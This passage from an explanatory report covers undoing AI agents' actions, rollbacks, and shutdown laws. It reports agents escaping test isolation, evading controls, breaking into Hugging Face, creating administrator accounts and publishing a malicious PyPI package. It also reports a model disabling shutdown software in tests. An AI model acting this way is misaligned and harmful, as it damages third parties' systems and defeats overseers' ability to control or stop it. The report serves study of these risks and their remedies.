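A human check of the registry was less encouraging. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the rest were higher because the reviewer thought recovery would be harder. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as R1, the reviewer put only one in that class. Much of the disagreement came from differing assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change, and a review by one co-author is not an independent test. The result is still a warning, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without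 asking first.

The researchers then applied the classifier to records of 2,158 earlier runs by agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The classifier would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which distinguished only between reading and changing things, would have caught 18. The difference arose entirely because the classifier treated some web page visits as possible data leaks, and it disappeared when the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading.

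This kind of safety requires a lot of human attention. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the classifier would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine times more than the simpler rule. The agents had originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of these would have finished without an interruption. People who face so many requests may start approving them unread. Old records aren't enough to determine whether they would, or whether the classifier would prevent any harm in practice.

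### Saving, logging, restoring and compensating

The classifier decides only whether an agent should ask. Whoever deploys the agent has to supply everything needed to undo an action.

Before the agent acts, the deployer's software has to identify what the action will change, save the present state and confirm that the copy exists. If it cannot, the action keeps the class it would have without a backup. In the paper's tests with files, edits without a confirmed backup counted as R4, and the system withheld them. A backup also restores only what it contains. A saved copy of an invoice does not reverse an automatic payment that the agent's edit has already triggered.

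The software then logs what the agent did, when, on whose authority, and which saved copy belongs to the action. Without this record, a person who discovers a mistake a week later may be unable to tell which of thousands of backups to use. The log must also remain intact if the operator restores the agent itself. If an agent pays a bill and crashes, and the operator restarts it from a state saved before the payment, it may pay the bill again. *Can You Undo It?* cites a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such repetition.

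Restoring an earlier version of a file can destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the day of a meeting in a shared document at 9 a.m. At 10 a.m. a colleague, who hasn't noticed the error, raises the budget in another paragraph. If someone spots the wrong day at 11 a.m. and restores the version from before the agent's edit, the colleague's budget change is lost too.

| Version of the document | Meeting | Budget |
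|---|---|---|
| Copy saved before the agent's edit | Tuesday | $5,000 |
| After the agent's edit | Thursday | $5,000 |
| After the colleague's edit | Thursday | $6,000 |
| After restoring the saved copy | Tuesday | $5,000 |
| After removing only the agent's edit | Tuesday | $6,000 |

Suppose an agent enters the wrong day in a shared document, and a colleague then adds a new budget. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit would correct the day but erase the budget. A cautious program would first compare the current document with the version the agent left. If they differed, it would change nothing and call a person. A program can do better with a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify each editor's changes, then removes only the agent's. If the colleague had instead edited the same line as the agent, say to "Thursday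 at 3 p.m.", the program couldn't tell which words to keep, and a person would have to decide.

The researchers got these results with each of four test files. They made the edits one after another, so the tests don't cover a colleague who is typing while the restoration runs. None of the three methods undoes anything outside the document, so if the colleague had already booked a room for Thursday, the booking would remain.

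Undoing an action can also destroy legitimate work done after it. In one test, the researchers created a database table, added a row to it as a later user might, and then undid the first step by deleting the table. This returned the database to its exact original state but also erased the later row. Anyone testing an undo procedure therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work has survived.

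Even the examples in the first table have exceptions. Git's documented way of undoing a saved version worked in ordinary cases but lost information when Git was partway through combining two lines of work. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Before treating an action as restorable, a deployer needs to test the recovery under the conditions in which the agent will work.

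If the earlier state can't be restored, the deployer has to compensate for the action, for example by sending a correction to everyone who received a false message. The deployer should specify in advance what this will cost and what result the affected people would accept. A refund alone may be far too little. If an agent wrongly cancels a flight, the airline can return the fare, but the passenger may have to pay three times as much for another seat that day.

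### Rollback between institutions

A company can restore its own files but can't take money back out of another company's account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared arrangements, called rollbacks, for such cases. An institution would need both the technical means to void or reverse an agent's action and a standard way for other people to request this.

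Some means of undoing agents' actions already exist. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and American law lets customers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Chan and colleagues propose extending such arrangements to more kinds of action and preparing them to handle many more requests. They also suggest that people could agree beforehand on when an action would be undone. For example, two users might let their agents trade with each other on the condition that the deal is void if a neutral monitor finds that one agent has manipulated the other.

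Much of the burden of this protection falls on the other party. A shop that has sold 1,000 chairs to customers' agents has to decide how many to reorder. If customers might undo 2 to 20 percent of the sales, between 800 and 980 will stand, and the shop has to stock and staff for the whole range. Making every sale final after 48 hours would reduce the uncertainty, but a customer who noticed a mistake on the third day would have no remedy. Because the institutions that must carry out rollbacks may resist them, Chan and colleagues think governments may have to encourage rollbacks, as with credit cards.

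Someone also has to review requests to undo agents' actions. If agents made a million purchases a day, users disputed 1 percent of them and each dispute took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 200 full-time reviewers. AI systems could do some of it, but someone would then have to undo any reversals they made by mistake.

Chan and colleagues leave the abuse of rollbacks as a question for research. For example, a buyer who has changed their mind could blame the agent. To disprove the claim, the seller would need to see the buyer's instructions to the agent, which might contain private information. Honest users could also become careless, since someone else would bear the losses from their agents' errors, and developers would have less reason to prevent those errors. The paper suggests treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of each loss. That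 would discourage carelessness but leave people who can't afford the premium without protection.

The proposal seems too optimistic about leaks of sensitive information. It accepts that nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot, yet it includes leaks among the actions that a standard undo procedure could address. A bank can return money in full, but *Can You Undo It?* puts disclosure in R4 even if the sender can delete the message.

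### When laboratories' agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before it knew whose agents were responsible, reports that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials (passwords and digital keys). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean.

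OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems, which the agents had attacked. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI described removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, wiping and reinstalling the machines it knew they had compromised, and starting to rebuild a whole cluster. It also shut down the main model involved.

Both companies could rebuild machines because they controlled them and had clean software to install. Replacing a credential leaves any copies of the old one in place but makes them useless. No similar remedy exists for the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded from Hugging Face, or for the rows of a private dataset that one agent copied into a public dataset.

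OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in early July the company rebuilt an internal service that the agents had overloaded. The rebuild happened to erase a message board on which the agents had been sharing discoveries, but by 8 July they had made another. Stopping earlier agents would not have removed the files they had left behind, and on 19 July agents running on a different model found those files and used them to regain administrator access.

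To undo the agents' actions, the companies first had to find them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days by matching the agents' logs with its own records. There may have been others it couldn't recover. Logs also help only if people understand them. OpenAI's staff had investigated suspicious activity during the tests as early as 27 June and decided they didn't need to stop testing.

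OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

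In one of the three cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Removing the package kept it from spreading further but did not repair those systems, which their owners would have had to check and fix separately. One belonged to a security company. The model had obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure, so cleaning the first machine would not have been enough.

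The most serious effects were at another organisation, where Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live business data. The organisation can change the credentials, but it can't undo the access to the data.

The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was helping them with repairs and still trying to reach the third. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic did not notify anyone affected until 27 July. By then, a company that keeps its backups for 30 days would have had no copy from before an April intrusion.

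These accounts come from the companies whose agents did the damage and from one victim, though OpenAI had an outside security firm check its main findings. They also show a limit of requiring permission before risky actions. Publishing a package for strangers to download belongs in R4, and a person who saw the request would presumably have refused it. But Anthropic and its testing partner did not know that the model could reach the internet, so they had no reason to put a checkpoint there. OpenAI had controls on the route its agents took, but the agents got around them.

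## Information that has already spread

Copying a file takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice. Nobody keeps a list of who holds the copies. Even if investigators found and erased every copy, people who had read the file would still know what it said, and a model trained on the text might still hold some of it in its weights. The spread of information is therefore harder to reverse than a deployment, which its operator can end, or a capability, which at least needs hardware.

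### Secrecy, access and usefulness

After a leak, people may try to make the information known only to its authorised holders again. They may try to reduce access, for instance by asking a search engine to drop a page. Or they may try to make the information less useful without removing the copies.

If a thief publishes the passwords of a shop's customers, the shop can reset them all that afternoon. The list may stay online for decades, but the passwords on it no longer open any account at the shop, though they may still open accounts elsewhere if customers reused them. A leaked medical history can't be reset, because a patient can't change the fact that a doctor treated her for depression at 19. Deleting the page reduces access, and a law against discrimination can stop an honest employer from acting on what he has read, but neither measure does much to stop a blackmailer.

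Restoring secrecy is realistic only when the people holding the information are few, known and cooperative, as when a hospital emails a record to the wrong clinic and the clinic deletes it unread. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme, mainly for older people. How much secrecy could be restored depends on where the contents went. If they stayed in logs on OpenAI's own machines, the company could delete them and let an outsider verify the deletion. If the agent had copied them to a public site, as OpenAI's agents did with rows of a private dataset in the Hugging Face attack, deleting OpenAI's copies would have done very little to restore secrecy.

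### What Anthropic published about encryption

In late November 2026 the information that worried people was mathematical. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depend on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Quantum computers calculate using the physics of very small particles, and a large enough one could solve these problems, but the publicly known machines are still too small and fragile. To prepare for larger ones, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods meant to withstand both kinds of computer. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, grids of points in many dimensions.

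On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a quantum attack on some of the problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. Two weeks earlier, the company had shared its results with outside cryptographers, several of whom then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

The group's assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains why an important result in theory has no practical use at present. These lattices are built from components of size *n*, and a number *k* sets how many components there are. For a fixed *k*, the cost of the new attack grows as

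*n*^O(log *n*).

Suppose an attack takes 2 to the power *E* operations. If that number grows exponentially with *n*, *E* is proportional to *n*, so doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles *E*. In the new attack, *E* grows roughly as (log₂ *n*)², which rises only 27 percent, from 64 to 81. Making the components bigger would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256, and their stronger versions raise *k* instead. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits.

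Anthropic said the findings had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. In *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that companies should be encouraged to attack cryptography with their best models, because a method earns trust by surviving such attempts.

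Anthropic can't withdraw the attack now. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect that someone will improve it soon, but it is unclear whether any improvement will make the real standards easier to break. Defenders can also learn from the same papers which designs look safer, which they could not have done if the attack had been kept secret.

A rumour that RSA had been broken spread well before the papers appeared. As Tom's Hardware recounts in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to break the mathematics behind RSA, and that he didn't know how much to believe them. Four days later an app developer posted that a laboratory was rumoured to have cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a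 few people. Aaronson has since struck his comment through, but *Nature* and the *Guardian*, among others, quoted his opinion on the matter. The papers did not concern RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why people like him had been left to reassure the public.

### What the agencies and companies kept back

Two days after Anthropic's release, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect how secure some of today's encryption is. The agency described these findings and the older worry about quantum computers as together a significant threat, and urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum methods.

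In a second, calmer statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency jointly wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The two statements are compatible, because a discovery can weaken a method without making it easy to break this year, and can threaten a few systems without threatening most. But neither statement described the discoveries, so outsiders could not judge how much the words "immediate" and "widespread" should reassure them.

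That night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies jointly backed the call to migrate. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and added that he could not yet give all the details. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that when asked what was vulnerable, he said to assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

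Some cryptographers concluded that the companies had found something they had not published, and there is circumstantial evidence for this. The NSA left the lattice standards in place and told operators to remove several older methods, which would be odd advice if Anthropic's lattice attack were the main concern. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe those older methods as broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems. The quantum threat alone would justify removing them. The plural "companies" doesn't prove much either, because CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which build on a published OpenAI result and are slightly faster in theory.

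According to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* had also reported by 4 December that, before issuing the public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. The *Financial Times* added that the request did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers. Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied the reports.

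If the reports are right, the agency was trying to act while only a handful of people knew of the discovery, the one stage when secrecy is still easy. Such a pause cannot last indefinitely, because a rival with a similar model could make the same discovery independently. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only months in cyberattack skills. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the further danger that someone could steal a code-breaking method from the laboratory that found it. Even so, a delay of some months would help if people used it to replace the vulnerable encryption.

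### Why replacing encryption takes years

Nobody can make mathematicians forget a proof, so the remedy is to make it useless. For example, a fast method for breaking RSA can't expose data that no longer depend on RSA. Replacing encryption is like changing a leaked password, but it has to be done in a vast number of places.

The organisations have to find the old encryption before they can replace it. A bank may use it in its website, its cash machines, the software that checks its updates and the links to hundreds of suppliers. Many applications and devices come with their own built-in cryptography, so there is no single component to update. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* cites the security firm QuSecure for this explanation of why the work can take years. Some specialised devices are hard to upgrade, and the NSA warns that organisations that buy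 equipment now without quantum-resistant protection could have to replace the hardware later. Two machines that communicate must both support the new method, so an organisation that upgrades first often has to keep supporting the old method until its partners have upgraded too.

Fully replacing the Triple DES standard with its successor, AES, took 23 years, according to a NIST figure cited by Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells services for the current migration. NIST expects this migration to be much larger because every public-key algorithm must be replaced.

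American federal agencies must protect their most important systems with post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and with post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 for the rest. Companies that control their own software can move faster. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare has brought its target forward to 2027 and the networking company Tailscale has already begun to switch.

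The new methods may themselves fail, as the lattice papers suggest. CIRG still advises organisations to keep migrating, because their existing encryption would take far fewer quantum resources to break than ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It recommends the strongest version of the standards that each application can support, and hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to defeat both. It also wants systems designed so that engineers can quickly replace whichever method turns out to be weak. The NSA wants systems that can't be repaired at once to be isolated and monitored, which reduces access in the meantime.

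### Ciphertext that attackers already hold

New encryption protects only what people send or store with it. Suppose an intelligence service recorded a hospital's encrypted traffic in 2024. When the hospital upgrades its encryption in 2030, the service's copy will still be encrypted with the old method. If the service later learns to break that method, it can read everything it recorded.

The strategy is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), issued with two other American agencies, warned of it three years before the AI discoveries. In December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Nobody outside the adversaries' own services knows how much they hold.

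The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether an organisation should worry. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old method. Some data will be exposed too early if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Take a clinic whose records must stay secret for 20 years, which needs 5 years to migrate, and an attacker who will be able to break the old encryption in 10 years. Then 20 + 5 is greater than 10, and the clinic has a problem:

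| Record sent | Must stay secret until | Attacker can read it from | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 20 | Year 10 | 10 |
| In year 4 | Year 24 | Year 10 | 14 |
| In year 6, after migration | Year 26 | Not with this attack | 0 |

Migrating in 2 years instead of 5 would protect the record sent in year 4, but not the one sent today or those an attacker collected last year. If an AI discovery shortens *z* from 10 years to 3, today's record is exposed for 17 years instead of 10, and the clinic can't do anything about it. Philip Reiner, who runs the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that data adversaries have already stolen is on a tighter clock.

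Someone who breaks an old digital signature method can forge new documents, but other people can refuse to accept anything signed that way from then on. Secrets that have already been stolen can't be protected this way, which is one reason to replace key agreement before signatures, as the American deadlines do.

### How far corrections remove a false belief

When false information spreads, the people who need help are those who received it. Readers may keep using a false claim in their reasoning even after they have read and understood a newspaper's correction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

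In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied how information continues to influence people after it is corrected, using a story about a warehouse fire that earlier researchers had devised. Participants read in one message that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and in a later one that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did this much less often when the story gave them another cause, such as evidence of arson. A denial alone leaves the event unexplained, and people tend to explain it with what they heard first.

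Three reviews have combined many experiments to measure how well corrections work. Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published *Debunking* in 2017, and Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy published *How to Unring the Bell* in 2018. Walter and Riva Tukachinsky published a meta-analysis of the continued influence effect in 2020. The table gives the results in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. The last two reviews reported correlations (0.35 and −0.05), converted here to the same scale.

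| Review | Evidence | How far corrections reduced the false belief | Influence left, compared with people who never heard the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Albarracín and colleagues | 52 samples, 6,878 people | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy | 65 studies, 23,604 people | About 0.75 | |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | 32 studies, 6,527 people | | About 0.10 |

The reviews agree that corrections help but, on average, don't remove the whole effect. They disagree widely about how much remains. If 0.10 is right, the average corrected person ends up more misled than about 54 percent of people who never heard the claim, barely above the 50 percent expected if no effect remained. At 0.9 the figure would be about 82 percent. The 2017 review drew on fewer research reports, many of which used laboratory stories like the warehouse fire, and this may explain part of the gap. Walter and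 Murphy also found that corrections worked less well for politics (a correlation of 0.15) than for health (0.27). Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were weaker when people had heard the claim repeatedly, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction arrived late.

How many people a correction reaches can matter more than how well it is written. In an experiment, everyone in the corrected group sees the correction, but outside the laboratory it may reach only some of the people who saw the false report. If a false report reaches a million people and a correction reaches 100,000 of them, halving the report's influence on those 100,000 removes 5 percent of its total effect.

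In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people AI-generated videos of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but the video still affected the judgments of some people who believed the warning. Labels on AI-generated content, which several governments favour, will therefore probably not prevent all of the harm, even when viewers read and trust them.

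AI can also deliver corrections. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, describes an experiment in which 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is impressive for convictions that people had often held for years, though most of the belief remained. The participants had also agreed to the conversation and were paid for it, whereas people who have just shared a false video seldom volunteer to have it refuted.

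### A scanning error in the training data

False information can persist in machines and archives as well as in people's heads. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a plausible name for a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced the phrase to two papers that the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed in columns in the 1950s. When someone later scanned the papers, the software read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" on one side to "electron microscopy" on the other.

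Decades later the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. Here the likely cause was mistranslation, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and *scanning* electron microscopy is a common method. By 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One was retracted, though the retraction was contested, and the publisher Elsevier issued a correction for another.

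The three researchers tested whether language models had learned the error by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

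Nobody has shown that a model wrote the phrase into each of the 22 papers, and the two Iranian ones came before GPT-3. But an error can now pass from a bad scan into a model, from the model into a new paper, and from that paper into the next model's training data. Correcting one paper leaves the scan as it was, and models that have already learned from the scan won't change if a library fixes it. People noticed the phrase only because it is so odd, which also means developers could easily filter it out of future training data with a simple search. A wrong dosage or a slightly wrong date could spread the same way without giving readers a reason to look for its origin.

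### When permanent copies stop mattering

Information can become harmless even if copies of it last forever, because its value often depends on conditions that change by themselves or that people can change. A stolen one-time login code is useless after a minute. An attack plan loses its value when the battle is over, and the description of a software flaw matters less each time someone patches another machine. If a false rumour causes a run on a bank, a central bank can lend the bank money the next day, and a year later the posts that started the panic may no longer do any harm.

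In Mosca's inequality, *x* is how long information must stay secret. For the login code that is a minute, so it makes no difference if someone records it and breaks the encryption in 2036. Daniel Gardham, a lecturer at the University of Surrey, told Arab News that 2035 might be soon enough for a small bakery to upgrade, but that critical infrastructure needs to move sooner. The British government advised ordinary people to keep their devices up to date, because banks and phone makers will replace most of the old encryption for them.

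The information that could do the most harm is often the least likely to lose its value with time. A diplomat's sources may be in danger for as long as they live. A genome keeps its value even longer, because a child inherits half of each parent's DNA. Someone who decrypts a patient's genetic record in 2045 could still learn of a disease risk in a daughter born after the clinic sent it.

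## What laws and emergency plans would need to provide

When the American government restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic shut the model down within hours. The company controlled the service and obeyed the order, and most of its customers could switch to another model. Laws and emergency plans also have to work when a developer has lost track of some copies or refuses to act, or when a hospital can't operate without the system.

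### Five requirements

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to choose which crew to send to each call. The developer runs the system in two data centres, and the ambulance service keeps a third copy on its own machines in case its internet connection fails. One night crews start arriving at the wrong addresses. To reverse this deployment safely, the people responsible need five things:

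1. They need to know where every copy runs. If the developer shuts down only the data centre copies, the local copy will take over and may make the same mistakes.
2. Someone needs the legal authority to order a shutdown if the developer disagrees or can't be reached.
3. The operator needs a tested way to stop the system. Otherwise an engineer may discover at 3 a.m. that only an absent colleague has the password.
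4. Users need a fallback, such as dispatchers with maps, radios and enough recent practice to choose the crews themselves.
5. Whoever gives the order needs evidence of when to act. The fault might lie in the AI system, the map or an intruder's interference.

An AI system may interfere with its own shutdown. Geo News (2026) reports that the Chinese group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Although the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, it disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when told to allow the shutdown. Operators should therefore be able to cut a system's power or network connection from equipment that the system can't reach.

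Evidence can be hard to get during an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that researchers have said a great deal about preventing a loss of control and very little about what to do afterwards. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for systems that work against their operators. The ambulance system could have a circuit breaker that hands calls to human dispatchers after three wrong addresses in an hour. A system that hides its errors would never trip it, so the dispatchers would also need reports from the crews.

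### Powers that already exist

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system from reaching new customers, and recall as getting it back from existing customers or disabling it for them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

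The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay. But Article 93 sets no emergency timetable and does not require providers to rehearse a shutdown. The article also works much better for closed models, since a company cannot recall other people's copies of an open-weight model.

American regulators have gone further in one respect by ordering companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children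 without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models based on images of its shoppers, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

Deleting the whole model avoids having to find one person's data in its weights. But the FTC ordered deletion to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and a company could still train a similar model on lawfully obtained data. The orders also followed long investigations, so they are a poor precedent for an emergency.

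Export controls worked much faster against Fable 5, but they regulate who may receive a technology, and the officials were worried about what the model could do.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) for AI emergencies. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, stop them from processing requests, and cut off all users or particular ones. According to Anadolu Agency, the government would order companies to act but would not have a switch of its own.

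The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The operator must also offer the system to others as a service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
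- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

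The response must be proportionate. The department must consider, when it writes its rules, requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

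A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is a severe penalty for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to pay the fine and keep defying the order. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which might matter more to a company of that size.

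Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and that Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January.

### California and the FRONTIER Act

In November 2026 the administration of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state have a similar power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to build in a means of shutdown, according to the California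 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Under California's proposal, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. State emergency officials would investigate after every order and update their safety guidance.

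CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes proposals that would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. California law already sets a 24-hour limit if the threat is imminent. The proposals are not binding, and state legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

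| Requirement | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies run | The Commission can demand information | Officials inspect after an order | Auditors have access to models |
| Authority | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Proportionate orders after an incident | Immediate orders before or after harm |
| Tested way to stop | No specific duty for general-purpose models | Companies must keep the ability; detailed standards are voluntary | Developers must demonstrate the ability |
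| Fallback for users | No specific duty | The department must consider backups and earlier versions | Least restrictive effective measure |
| Evidence | Incident reports and evaluations | Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 48 hours and continuing independent tests |

Neither the EU Act nor the American bill requires a register of running copies. This matters little if one company runs a model at a few sites, but much more if customers run it on their own machines, as the ambulance service does.

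A second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would mainly provide evidence about how developers manage risk. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, decide on deployment and respond to incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed auditors. An auditor might reveal that a company's shutdown procedure had never worked, but someone would still need the power to order a shutdown.

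The FRONTIER Act could also block part of California's plan. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding substantive requirements on audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the text of the revised bill had still not been published.

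### Objections to shutdown powers

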